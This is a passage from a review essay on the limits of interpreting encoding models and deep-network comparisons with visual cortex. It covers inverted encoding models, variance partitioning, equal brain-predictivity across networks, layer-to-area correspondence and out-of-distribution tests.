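Inverted encoding models, a popular method in human brain imaging, show how the feature fallacy can affect the published result itself. The method starts with a few hypothetical detectors, called "channels", each tuned to one value of a stimulus, such as one orientation. The researcher calculates how strongly each grating shown to the participant would drive each channel, and fits each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the channel responses. The researcher then inverts the fitted model to estimate how active each channel was during new recordings.

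The result is usually a smooth curve that peaks at the orientation shown and closely resembles a neuron's tuning curve. Researchers have used such curves to describe how populations of neurons represent a stimulus and how attention or memory changes that representation.

Gardner and Liu tested this reading on simulated data. They built 100 voxels from neurons whose tuning curves had a single peak, and simulated 27 presentations of each of eight orientations. The model's channels, however, had two peaks, about 67 degrees apart. When noise was low, the recovered curve also had two peaks, though no simulated neuron did. The two-peaked channels were an invertible mixture of single-peaked ones, so both sets of channels explained exactly the same variance. Channels scrambled with random numbers explained the same variance too, but the recovered curves looked random.

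With more noise, the same two-peaked channels produced a curve with one peak. A researcher who compared a noisy condition with a less noisy one could conclude that the representation had changed shape when only the noise had changed.

In *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) object to calling these results arbitrary. Once the researcher has stated the channels, the data determine the curve, and anyone who prefers other channels can convert the curve to those. Comparisons between conditions still hold after the conversion. In their simulation, the neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one condition as in the other, and the recovered curve was larger in that condition whether the channels had one peak or two.

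They add that the argument would apply to nearly every model in neuroscience. A receptive field is normally a map of positions, and a Fourier transform would turn it into a list of striped patterns without losing anything, yet nobody concludes that receptive fields are arbitrary. This is a fair point about receptive fields. The change of basis preserves the response to every image, so that response function is a real finding about the cell, but neither version of the map gives any reason to say that the cell encodes positions rather than stripes.

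Sprague and colleagues accept most of this. They say the curve is one possible depiction of what the population represents, and that even a clear peak doesn't prove the brain signals represent the modelled feature. In visual cortex, a voxel's preferred orientation can result from the part of the visual field it covers, so an orientation model may be picking up position.

Gardner and Liu avoided the problem by using the same fitted model to calculate how probable each orientation was, given the recorded responses. The resulting curve of probabilities had a single peak at the true orientation, even when the channels had two peaks, because it describes the stimulus, which doesn't depend on the choice of channels. It shows how much information about orientation the responses carry.

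### Why fitted weights mislead

Even within one set of features, the fitted weights may not show which features matter most. When features are correlated, an important feature can get a small weight and an unimportant one a large weight.

A hypothetical cell responds only to the contours of faces. Face contours and background contours vary independently and by equal amounts across the images. The model has two features, the total amount of contour and the amount in the background. The best prediction is total minus background, so the background feature gets a weight of −1, even though it is uncorrelated with the response on its own. Someone reading the weights would conclude that background contours suppress the cell, but they have no effect on it. The same model has weights of 1 and 0 when it is rewritten with face contours and background contours as the features.

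It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a neuron doesn't encode a feature because the feature's weight is zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two predictors are equally informative, a sparsity penalty may keep one and give the other a weight of zero, and that the choice is largely chance. A weight describes what a feature adds given the other features and the penalty, so it can change when the modeller adds or removes another feature. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting only how well whole models predict and how they compare with one another, rather than the weights.

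That may be stricter than necessary. Gardner and Liu defend using the weights of models built on Gabor filters to find the location and orientation to which a voxel is most sensitive. This use is different because researchers combine the weights with the features to predict the voxel's response. The predicted response to a vertical grating is the same in every basis, even though the weight on a "vertical" feature depends on the basis.

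### Comparing rival feature spaces

The strongest defence of encoding models is to accept all of this and give up claims about single features. A change of basis can convert one model into another only if both span the same space, and many interesting rival models don't. Gardner and Liu, despite their criticism of inverted models, describe a comparison of two such rivals, fitted to colour responses in the human visual area hV4. One model had six channels tuned to hues, and the other had four based on opposing signals from the eye's cone cells. No invertible matrix turns one into the other, so they could make different predictions, and the hue model fitted the data better.

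A fair comparison requires limiting how flexible the fitted map can be. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) explains that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map could turn the features of a network's early layer into those of a later one, which would erase the difference between the two hypotheses. Likewise, in the binary simulation, a flexible map from decimal to binary would predict every digit perfectly. Restricting the map to weighted sums keeps the hypotheses distinguishable, but the result then depends on that restriction.

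The size of modern models weakens the defence further. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that, without a penalty, any two models with as many independent features as there are images fit the recorded responses perfectly, so the fit can't distinguish them. With the penalty, two network layers of that size are distinguished by the distribution of response profiles that each predicts. We can still learn from the winning model which images tend to evoke similar responses, but this is a fact about the population of neurons as a whole.

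Two feature spaces may also predict equally well for different reasons. Variance partitioning is the standard way to find out. The researcher fits a model with feature space *A*, another with *B*, and a third with both. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) gives the formulas:

unique to *A* = *R*²(*A* and *B*) − *R*²(*B*)

shared = *R*²(*A*) + *R*²(*B*) − *R*²(*A* and *B*)

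where *R*² is the share of the response's variance that a model explains. If *A* alone explains 40%, *B* alone 35%, and both together 45%, then 10% is unique to *A*, 5% is unique to *B*, and 30% is shared.

This can favour one feature space decisively. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* applies the method to fMRI responses to photographs of scenes. One model used the strength of stripes at different orientations and scales (Fourier power), one used how far away the scene looked, and one used the kinds of object in it. In V1, only the Fourier power model explained variance that the other two couldn't. In the areas that respond most to scenes, all three models predicted accurately, and they explained the same variance. Distant landscapes tend to contain different objects and patterns of stripes from close-up rooms, so the experiment couldn't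 determine which of the three properties, if any, the responses in those areas depend on.

### How much variance partitioning can settle

When the features overlap heavily, most of the explained variance can be shared between them. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write a model of human visual cortex as readable code, with no trained network inside. The final program has 14 explicit computations, such as Gabor filtering and measuring contour curvature. On a second dataset, it predicted responses in early visual areas as well as AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects, did. Because its features are known, the program is a good test of how far explained variance can be attributed to particular features.

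The researchers found that 88% to 96% of the model's squared correlation with the responses was shared among correlated computations. One computation classifies local shading into shapes such as pits, ridges and bumps. By a measure that depends on the fitted weights, it supplied 38% of the prediction in V1. When the researchers refitted the model without it, the loss was between 0.7% and 1.5% in every area. The other computations could therefore replace nearly all of its contribution, so the 38% figure does not show that V1 encodes surface shape.

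The small unique portions still differed between areas. A computation that tracks which visual features occur together uniquely explained 4.9% in an area that responds to faces, and nothing in V1 or its two neighbours. This is decent evidence that the areas differ, but much weaker evidence about what any of them represents. Mehta and colleagues say that their results show which computations predict responses, but do not identify unique causal mechanisms.

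Adding more nameable features doesn't necessarily help. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicts fMRI responses to stories from about 6,700 features extracted from a language model. Because the features are correlated, they vary along only about 1,200 effective dimensions, so they aren't 6,700 separate hypotheses about the brain.

The method used to fit several feature spaces together also affects how much accuracy each one is credited with. The usual software, from Dupré la Tour and colleagues, uses banded ridge regression, which sets a separate penalty for each feature space in each voxel, and then divides the joint model's accuracy between the spaces. Separate penalties improve prediction, partly because a heavy penalty can remove a useless feature space from the model. But if the penalty removes a space that overlapped with another,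 all the accuracy they shared is credited to the one that remains.

Unique variance can also mislead. In the face-contour example, total contour alone explains 50% of the response, background contour alone explains nothing, and the two together explain 100%. The formulas give background contour a unique contribution of 50%, although the cell does not respond to the background, and the shared portion comes out at −50%. Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression probably inflates some of its own estimates of unique variance, though these are so small that correcting them would only strengthen the conclusion.

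Removing every correlation wouldn't solve the whole problem. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be uncorrelated with equal variances, so that *g*₁ and *g*₂ are uncorrelated as well. Nothing is shared in either description, and every bit of explained variance belongs to exactly one feature. For the two cells from earlier, variance partitioning gives:

| Cell's response | Vertical edges (*f*₁) | Horizontal edges (*f*₂) | Overall strength (*g*₁) | Vertical minus horizontal (*g*₂) |
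|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*f*₁ + *f*₂ | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 2*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

All of these figures are correct. The second cell can be described accurately as depending equally on vertical and horizontal edges, or as depending only on overall edge strength. Variance partitioning can divide the explained variance between any two groups of features a researcher proposes, but it gives no reason to prefer one grouping over another.

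## Why do very different networks predict the same neurons about equally well?

Comparing whole feature spaces avoids the problem that a modeller can rewrite the same features in another basis. But we learn little from it about what neurons encode unless some spaces predict neural responses better than others. Modern networks often predict them about equally well, even when their designs are very different and their features aren't just the same ones in another basis.

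*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with between 8 and 201 layers. The study used fMRI recordings from the human counterpart of IT in 24 people, who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. It predicted how much the activity patterns for each of the 1,891 pairs of images would differ, rather than the response of each voxel. This method is called representational similarity analysis. For a model, the table *G* = ΦΦᵀ determines these differences, because the squared distance between the features of images *i* and *j* is *G*ᵢᵢ + *G*ⱼⱼ − 2*G*ᵢⱼ.

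Training the networks to recognise objects raised the share of explainable variance they explained by 57%. The researchers then reduced each layer to its 100 strongest dimensions and fitted weights for those dimensions and for the layers. On new images and new people, this improved the match by a further 124%. After training and fitting, all nine networks did equally well.

The test used only 62 images, so it might have missed modest differences. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result with 224 networks. Many of them predicted the responses of human visual cortex about equally well, although their internal representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues concluded that the standard methods for linking networks to brains "may be too flexible".

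Different networks can also predict responses about equally well while all being wrong in the same way. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses. None fully captured how higher visual areas respond to real-world objects, or how lower or higher areas respond to artificial ones. The networks fell short to a similar degree regardless of their architecture or training.

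Even a network with random weights can predict neural responses fairly well. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, found only a small difference in how well trained and untrained networks predicted responses in V1, though training clearly improved predictions in V2, V4 and IT. Where untrained networks predict almost as well as trained ones, a good score is weak evidence that neurons encode what a network learned from its task.

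Training matters more across the cortex as a whole. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv3, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images. During training, the correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI responses rose from 0.03 to 0.09, averaged over voxels, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Increasing the network's size from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights made much less difference, raising the average only from 0.096 to 0.107.

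### Shared design, flexible fits and many dimensions

Storrs and colleagues suggest that the networks predict about equally well because of what they have in common. All nine pass images through many layers of nonlinear filters, each covering a limited part of the image. But Conwell and colleagues had already reported, in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), that networks without convolution predicted brain responses about as well as networks with it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

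Another possible cause is the way networks are fitted to neurons. Storrs and colleagues describe two hypothetical networks that have learned the same oriented filters in different proportions. Suppose one has 50 units for vertical edges and 50 for horizontal edges, and the other has 90 and 10. Increasing the vertical edge strength by one unit moves the first network's activations by a squared distance of 50, and the second's by 90. For horizontal edges, the squared distances are 50 and 10. Which images are most similar therefore depends on the network. But a fitted weighted sum of either network's activations can produce any mixture of vertical and horizontal edge strength, such as 3*f*₁ + *f*₂, where *f*₁ is the vertical strength and *f*₂ the horizontal. With enough data, the two networks therefore predict a neuron equally well.

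In their 2021 comparison, Conwell and colleagues found that this reweighting improved predictions substantially. The fitted weights worked just as well on thousands of new images, so the improvement isn't overfitting. But the score measures how well a network's features can predict neural responses once they are reweighted, and the fitted weights may differ a lot from the network's own.

Flexible fitting helps most when a layer offers many different directions to combine. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measure this with effective dimensionality. To calculate it, they first find the layer's principal components. The first is the weighted sum of units, with weights of fixed total length, that varies most across images. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.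 If the variances along these components are λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, …, then

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

Take a layer with three units and a total variance of 6:

| Variances along the three components | Calculation | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 36/36 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 36/18 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 36/12 | 3 |

In the first case the three units always rise and fall together, so they amount to a single feature. In the last case they vary equally in every direction.

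Elmoznino and Bonner calculated the effective dimensionality of 568 layers, mostly from one family of convolutional networks, and compared it with how well each layer predicted macaque IT. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted better. This held among trained networks, among untrained networks, and among layers at the same depth. The relation was weaker in most other brain areas and absent in macaque V1.

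Elmoznino and Bonner's explanation is mostly geometric. If a layer varies along only one direction, it can predict a neuron only if the neuron happens to follow that direction. With hundreds of directions, some weighted sum of them is much more likely to come close to the neuron's response. They point out that such layers should predict better even if the brain's own responses vary along only a few directions. A high score may therefore reflect how many directions the layer varies along, and most of its features may have nothing to do with the neuron.

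It is less clear how far this explains the ties. Conwell and colleagues found no correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction across their diverse trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that a network's architecture affects the variances for reasons unrelated to learning, so dimensionality can be compared only between similar architectures. They also averaged each filter's output over positions in the image before calculating dimensionality, whereas Conwell and colleagues did not. The reply is reasonable, but if dimensionality can't be compared across different architectures, it can't show why they tie. In hearing research, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) reports that dimensionality correlates with prediction but does not explain it.

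### How equal scores can have different causes

Canatar and colleagues give an exact account of how a layer's dimensions affect its score. A principal component takes a value for every image, and these values form a pattern of response across the images. The error of a ridge regression is then a sum over patterns:

error = *W*₁*E*₁ + *W*₂*E*₂ + *W*₃*E*₃ + …

*W*ᵢ is the share of the neural response that lies along pattern *i*, so the *W*s measure how the layer's patterns line up with the neurons. *E*ᵢ measures how much error remains along that pattern after fitting. It depends on the number of training images, the penalty and the strengths of the patterns in the layer, but not on the neurons. Regression needs fewer images to fit strong patterns than to fit weak ones.

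Suppose all the neural variance lies along two patterns in each of two layers. In layer A, the patterns account for 0.6 and 0.4 of the variance, with remaining errors of 0.1 and 0.5, so the total error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. In layer B, they account for 0.9 and 0.1, with remaining errors of 0.2 and 0.8, so the total error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The layers get the same score even though layer B has a pattern that matches the neurons better and layer A has patterns that are easier to learn from the available images.

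Across 516 layers from 32 networks, the formula's predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in actual error in V4 and IT, and 90% in V1 and V2. Even when layers had similar total errors, the error often came mostly from a few patterns in some layers and from many patterns in others. The researchers attribute trained networks' advantage over untrained ones mainly to better alignment with the neural responses. Training therefore brings a network's features closer to the brain's responses, but the total score can't show which features came closer.

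### Changing the score while keeping the outputs

When two networks with different architectures differ by a few hundredths in Brain-Score, the architecture may not be the reason. Huang and colleagues tested how much a single network's score could change while its outputs stayed almost the same.

The weights of a large network can usually change in many directions without much effect on its outputs. Huang and colleagues find these directions from the curvature of a loss that measures how far the outputs have drifted from the originals. They take a small step along the flat directions, correct any drift with ordinary training steps, and recalculate the curvature. To steer towards a goal, they find the weight change that would help most and multiply its component along each direction by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the curvature in that direction and μ is a fixed threshold. This leaves the component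 unchanged where the curvature is zero and reduces it to a tenth where λ = 9μ.

Researchers steered vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information from them. They steered each network up and down on a simplified measure of neural predictivity. To compute this measure, they fitted a ridge regression to inferior temporal (IT) cortex responses on half of the steering images and correlated its predictions with the responses on the other half. They then calculated the official Brain-Score for IT at the two ends of the steering range.

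| Comparison | Low score | High score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86-million-weight transformer, images and sites used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Same transformer, new images and new sites | | | 0.039 |
| 22-million-weight transformer, held-out images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |
| Seven different architectures | | | about 0.074 |

The steered versions still gave the same top label as the original for at least 94% of images. Scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed, so the steering affected something specific to IT.

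The difference of 0.101 is somewhat inflated because part of the change was tailored to particular images and recording sites. On new images and sites, the difference was 0.039, about half the spread across architectures. The smaller transformer's difference of 0.081 on held-out images is slightly larger than that spread. The researchers also deliberately sought extremes, and ordinary training may rarely produce differences this large. Even so, two versions of one network with the same architecture and original training, and nearly the same outputs, can differ in how well they predict neurons by as much as many pairs of competing models do. A small lead in IT is therefore weak evidence for any claim about which design or task the brain shares.

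### Function and representation can come apart

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that linear networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently. In these networks, an input *x* produces hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*h*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but the hidden activations become *Qh*, which is a change of basis. Unless *Q* is a rotation or reflection, this can change which inputs have similar hidden activations.

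An invertible *Q* would not affect an unpenalised linear fit to a neuron. But Braun and colleagues describe every optimal solution, and many of these also carry information that the task doesn't need. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be three uncorrelated properties of an image, and compare three networks as predictors of a neuron that follows *x*₃:

| Network | Hidden units | Output | Variance explained in the neuron |
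|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0% |
| B | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 100% |
| C | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0% |

Networks A and B compute the same function, but only B predicts the neuron, because it has a hidden unit for *x*₃ that doesn't affect its output. Networks A and C have identical hidden layers, so they would predict every neuron equally well even though they compute different functions.

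Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. How well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on whether it carried extra information, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations so that together they looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

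This freedom has limits in practice. Braun and colleagues show that when random noise disturbs the weights, the networks that perform best on average are those that keep both their hidden activity and their output weights small. Network B does worse than A under this noise because the activity of its extra unit passes through a noisy output weight and disturbs the result. In the robust networks, the training data fully determine which inputs look similar in the hidden layer. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does the need to perform well on new data.

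Synapses in the brain are also noisy, so the result suggests a reason why brains and trained networks might come to resemble each other. But even the most robust solutions are unique only up to a rotation or reflection, so the proof determines the similarities between inputs (the entries of *G*) but not which feature any single hidden unit carries.

### The match between layers and areas

Güçlü and van Gerven found that later network layers best predict later visual areas. This ordering seems more informative than a single score because it links successive stages of a network to successive stages of the brain. Raugel and colleagues found it again with DINOv3. Across brain regions, the position of the best-predicting layer correlated at 0.38 with distance from V1, a rough measure of a region's place in the hierarchy.

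Choosing a best layer can make a network's layers seem more distinct than they are. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* notes that in several networks trained on simple two-dimensional tasks, the higher layers kept the high predictive power of the lower ones.

Canatar and colleagues also found that networks can match different brain areas for different reasons. They calculated the error that would result from combining the patterns of a network's first or last layer with the strengths of either layer, meaning how strongly it varies along each pattern. For IT, the last layer's patterns reduced the error, as one would expect if later features resemble what IT responds to. For V1, the first layer's strengths reduced the error, and the choice of patterns made little difference. The early layers' advantage in V1 therefore seems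 to come from their strengths, not from patterns that align better with V1. The V1 data came from only 135 texture images, so a richer set might give a different answer.

The match between network layers and visual areas weakens further when networks are trained directly on brain data. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023) compares a network with a single branch for V1 to V4 with one that has a separate branch for each area. In the single-branch network, lower layers contributed most to the earlier areas, as in networks trained to recognise objects. In the multi-branch network, lower layers contributed equally to earlier and later areas, and the predictions were still highly accurate. Features learned for later areas also transferred to earlier ones no more easily than the reverse. Only the growth of receptive fields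 from V1 to V4 appeared in both networks. An accurate model of V4 doesn't have to compute V1's features first, so the usual ordering of layers can't by itself show that the brain builds V4's features from V1's.

A different method gives a different match between layers and brain areas. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, argue that if a layer corresponds to a brain area, activity from that area should be able to replace the layer's activity. They fitted a linear map from brain responses to the activations of one layer in VGG-16, an object recognition network. They then passed brain responses to new images through this map, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the network named the right object.

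In two human fMRI datasets, every area, including V1, worked best when connected to a late layer of the network. The images in the macaque recordings didn't fit the network's categories, so the test there compared the network's output with the brain area connected to its output for the image itself. V4 and IT again worked best with late layers. Standard analysis of the same macaque data showed the usual match between early areas and early layers, so the disagreement comes from the method.

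Sexton and Love conclude that all these areas carry information about object category, and that some of it reaches early areas through feedback from IT. Their timing analysis fits this account, because information that could drive the network's decision seemed to flow first from IT to V4, although overall firing flowed first from V4 to IT.

One objection is that the recordings are too coarse to reconstruct an early layer, which has many units and fine detail, whereas a late layer needs much less. Sexton and Love answer that anyone claiming a correspondence needs data good enough to support it, and that the network's later stages tend to remove added noise, not amplify it. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that V1 has been shown to correspond to an early layer, but it doesn't show that V1 corresponds to a late one. The standard method finds the layer that accounts for the most activity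 in an area, while the interface finds the layer through which that activity best supports a decision, so an area can have a different best layer on each test.

### Do good networks converge on shared dimensions?

A more optimistic explanation of the ties is that different networks may all have learned the same important things about images. The best evidence for this comes from Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They examined more than 200,000 principal components from networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training task. For each component, they measured how well other networks could predict it, which they call its universality, and how well fMRI responses from eight people could predict it.

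Neither the other networks nor the brain data predicted most components well, but both predicted a small minority well. The rank correlation between a component's universality (how well other networks predicted it) and how well brain activity predicted it was 0.65 among networks with different architectures and 0.68 among networks with different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because strong components tend to be universal, and controlling for each component's rank reduced the correlations to 0.40 and 0.32. Untrained networks also shared components with one another, but brain activity predicted these much less well.

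Chen and Bonner then kept only the five or ten most universal components of each network and repeated a representational similarity analysis. The match with visual cortex did not fall, and in trained networks it slightly improved. In late layers, the most universal components grouped images by meaning, with clusters for people, animals, food and sports. The least universal ones showed no such grouping.

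These results count against the idea that the resemblance comes entirely from flexible fitting. The researchers got similar results when they matched components one to one instead of fitting a weighted sum. They also found shared components in networks trained on quite different sets of natural images, though they describe that analysis as preliminary. But Raugel and colleagues found that the kind of training image affects how closely a network resembles the brain. Their closest matches came from the largest networks trained on the most human-centred photographs.

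The ten shared dimensions do not necessarily account for the prediction of individual neurons, because representational similarity analysis gives more influence to dimensions with high variance. A dimension with a hundredth of another's variance contributes, on average, only a hundredth as much to the squared distances between images, but an encoding model can compensate by giving it a weight ten times larger. The ten dimensions could therefore account for nearly all of the similarity score while a neuron's predicted response depends on weaker ones. This would fit Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that layers with more dimensions predict better. *Representation Biases* (2026) warns that comparisons between networks and brains may favour strongly represented features over important ones, because networks represent some features more strongly for reasons such as how complex the features are or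 how common they are in the training data.

The fact that networks converge on these dimensions also does not show that the task requires them. Huang and colleagues took a transformer trained on ImageNet and steered its representation away from the original while holding its outputs nearly fixed. Its weights changed by only 1.3%, and its recognition accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by a standard measure of similarity, the altered network was less like the original than any of the seven other trained networks they tested, and less like it than an untrained network. They also steered one transformer towards another, raising the average similarity between the two from 0.78 to 0.96, while the steered network kept 96% of its original predictions on the images used for steering. They suggest that trained networks may resemble one another because standard training methods reach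 only a narrow range of the available solutions.

That would weaken the inference from shared dimensions to a shared picture of reality, but the match with the brain would remain. Brains don't learn the way these networks do, and Chen and Bonner still found that the shared dimensions were the ones brain activity predicted best. Robustness to noisy weights might favour similar solutions in brains and networks. The evidence therefore supports the fairly strong claim that, at the level of populations, visual cortex and many trained networks treat many of the same images as alike, along dimensions that random filters do not supply.

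Agreement between networks doesn't show which particular features a neuron encodes. Chen and Bonner chose principal components as their dimensions, and note that other choices are possible. *G* determines how the components vary across images, so two networks with the same *G* have matching components even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. Shared features can be rewritten in another basis, just as one network's own features can, so the agreement gives no reason to say that a neuron encodes the original features rather than the rewritten ones.

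## Do the predictions hold when the images change?

Rewriting a model's features in another basis does not change its prediction for any image, so no set of images can distinguish the two versions. Many rival hypotheses about a neuron are easier to separate. They agree on most photographs only because two properties usually occur together, so images with one property but not the other can distinguish them. An experimenter can therefore find out whether a model has picked up the property that drives a cell or one that accompanies it, provided the test images are different enough from the ones used for fitting.

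### Faces and curvature

Suppose a cell responds only to curvature. It fires 10 spikes when an image contains strongly curved contours and 2 spikes when it doesn't, with no noise. A researcher who hasn't thought of curvature labels each of 1,000 photographs as a face or not a face. Half the photographs show faces, half are strongly curved, and the two properties agree on 80% of them:

| | Face | No face |
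|---|---|---|
| Strongly curved | 400 images, 10 spikes each | 100 images, 10 spikes each |
| Not strongly curved | 100 images, 2 spikes each | 400 images, 2 spikes each |

The cell fires an average of (400 × 10 + 100 × 2)/500 = 8.4 spikes for faces and 3.6 for other images. The face label correlates with the response at 0.6, so it explains 36% of the variance. But it explains none of the variance once curvature is fixed, because the cell fires 10 spikes for every strongly curved image and 2 for every other image, whether or not the image contains a face.

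A score of 36% would not satisfy premise 1, which requires prediction close to the noise ceiling, but a stronger correlation between the two properties would produce a high enough score. If each property is present in half the images, and both are present or both absent in a share *a* of them, their correlation is 2*a* − 1. When *a* is 98%, the correlation is 0.96, and the face label explains 92% of the variance in a cell that responds only to the other property.

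Adding curvature to the model as a second feature would reveal the mistake, but only if the researcher thinks of curvature and measures it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* gives the example of researchers looking for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when not. A neuron that responds only to colour will seem to respond to ripeness. The researchers can avoid this by using a variety that can be ripe while still green, so that colour and ripeness vary independently.

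### Three levels of generalisation

Testing on held-out photographs doesn't protect against this kind of error, because new photographs from the same source contain the same coincidence of faces and curves. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish levels of generalisation according to how far the test images differ from the ones used for fitting. The face-label model would do well on the first two levels and fail on the third:

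| Test | Correlation for the face-label model | What success at this level supports |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings, same images | 0.6 | The model predicts responses to these particular images |
| New images of the same kind | About 0.6 | It predicts responses to images in which faces and curves go together as they do here |
| New kind of image, with faces and curves independent | 0 | It predicts responses even when the usual coincidence is broken |

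If the experimenter went further and chose images on which the two properties agreed only 20% of the time, the correlation would be −0.6.

The lowest level is enough when an experiment can test everything the claim covers, as in the studies Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention of how motor cortex represents the five fingers. But no experiment can show every possible image. To find out whether their cat-and-dog decoder relies on ears or eyes, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest testing it on artificial images that contain only some of the distinguishing features.

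### From natural films to dots and noise

The most extensive recent test at the third level was done in mice. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a deep network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the network's core, which computes the visual features, and reused it to model new mice. For each new mouse, they fitted only the weights from features to neurons and the corrections for eye position, running and pupil size.

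They fitted these parts using only natural videos. They tested the model on stimuli that no part of it had been trained on, including still photographs, drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, patterns of moving noise, and fields of randomly placed dots that drift together. Earlier models trained on natural videos had done poorly on such stimuli.

With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median score for Gabor patches exceeded 0.55 of the noise ceiling. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. The shared core also helped with every other type of stimulus. A score of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the explainable variance, so the median neuron's responses to Gabor patches were still mostly unexplained.

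The comparison of tuning is more impressive. Wang and colleagues showed moving noise to three mice and measured the preferred orientations of their neurons. They then ran the model on the same noise and measured the preferred orientations of the corresponding simulated neurons. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, the two estimates differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. For neurons with strong spatial tuning, the two estimates of the receptive field's centre were about 2 degrees of visual angle apart.

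If the model relied on features that only correlate with orientation in natural videos, it probably wouldn't recover these preferences from noise. The result is therefore good evidence that, for well-tuned cells, the model's success doesn't depend on correlations specific to natural scenes.

We learn less from it about the features themselves. Each neuron has 512 fitted weights on the core's features. Using only these weights, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But an unpenalised linear classifier would do just as well if the 512 features were mixed into 512 others, so this result isn't evidence for the core's own features over mixtures of them.

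### The case for controlled experiments

Most comparisons between networks and brains stop at the second level. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that this is a basic flaw because collections of natural images don't test which features are responsible for a good prediction. A network may therefore predict well while having little in common with biological vision. They think models should have to explain experiments that vary one property while holding others fixed, and that vision psychology already has many such results that networks mostly fail to explain.

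The concern that natural images make models look better than they are predates deep networks. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, ran a simple model of V1, which should be poor at recognising objects, on a standard test made of natural photographs. The model beat the best recognition systems of the day. Although the photographs looked varied, they evidently let a system succeed without recognising objects across changes in position, size and pose, which is the hard part of the problem. Pinto and colleagues then designed a seemingly simpler test that deliberately varied these properties.

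Controlled tests have also found differences between people and deep networks. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, added two kinds of noise to pictures of objects. Standard networks were unusually vulnerable to white noise, in which each pixel varies independently, and performed better with noise that varied smoothly across the image. People showed a qualitatively different pattern, which a benchmark of clean photographs would not have revealed.

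Agreement between people and networks can also depend on which images the researcher picks. A prominent study reported that people partly share networks' interpretations of adversarial images, which look meaningless but which networks confidently label as objects. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined this finding in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, with five experiments that controlled how the images were made and selected. Agreement was much weaker and more variable than the original study suggested, and there was none for some well-known ways of making the images.

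Even randomly chosen images can mislead. According to *Gloss perception*, correlations across such images tend to overstate how alike people and models are. If both judge most surfaces correctly, for example, their answers will correlate even if they use different cues. Images that one of them misjudges are more informative.

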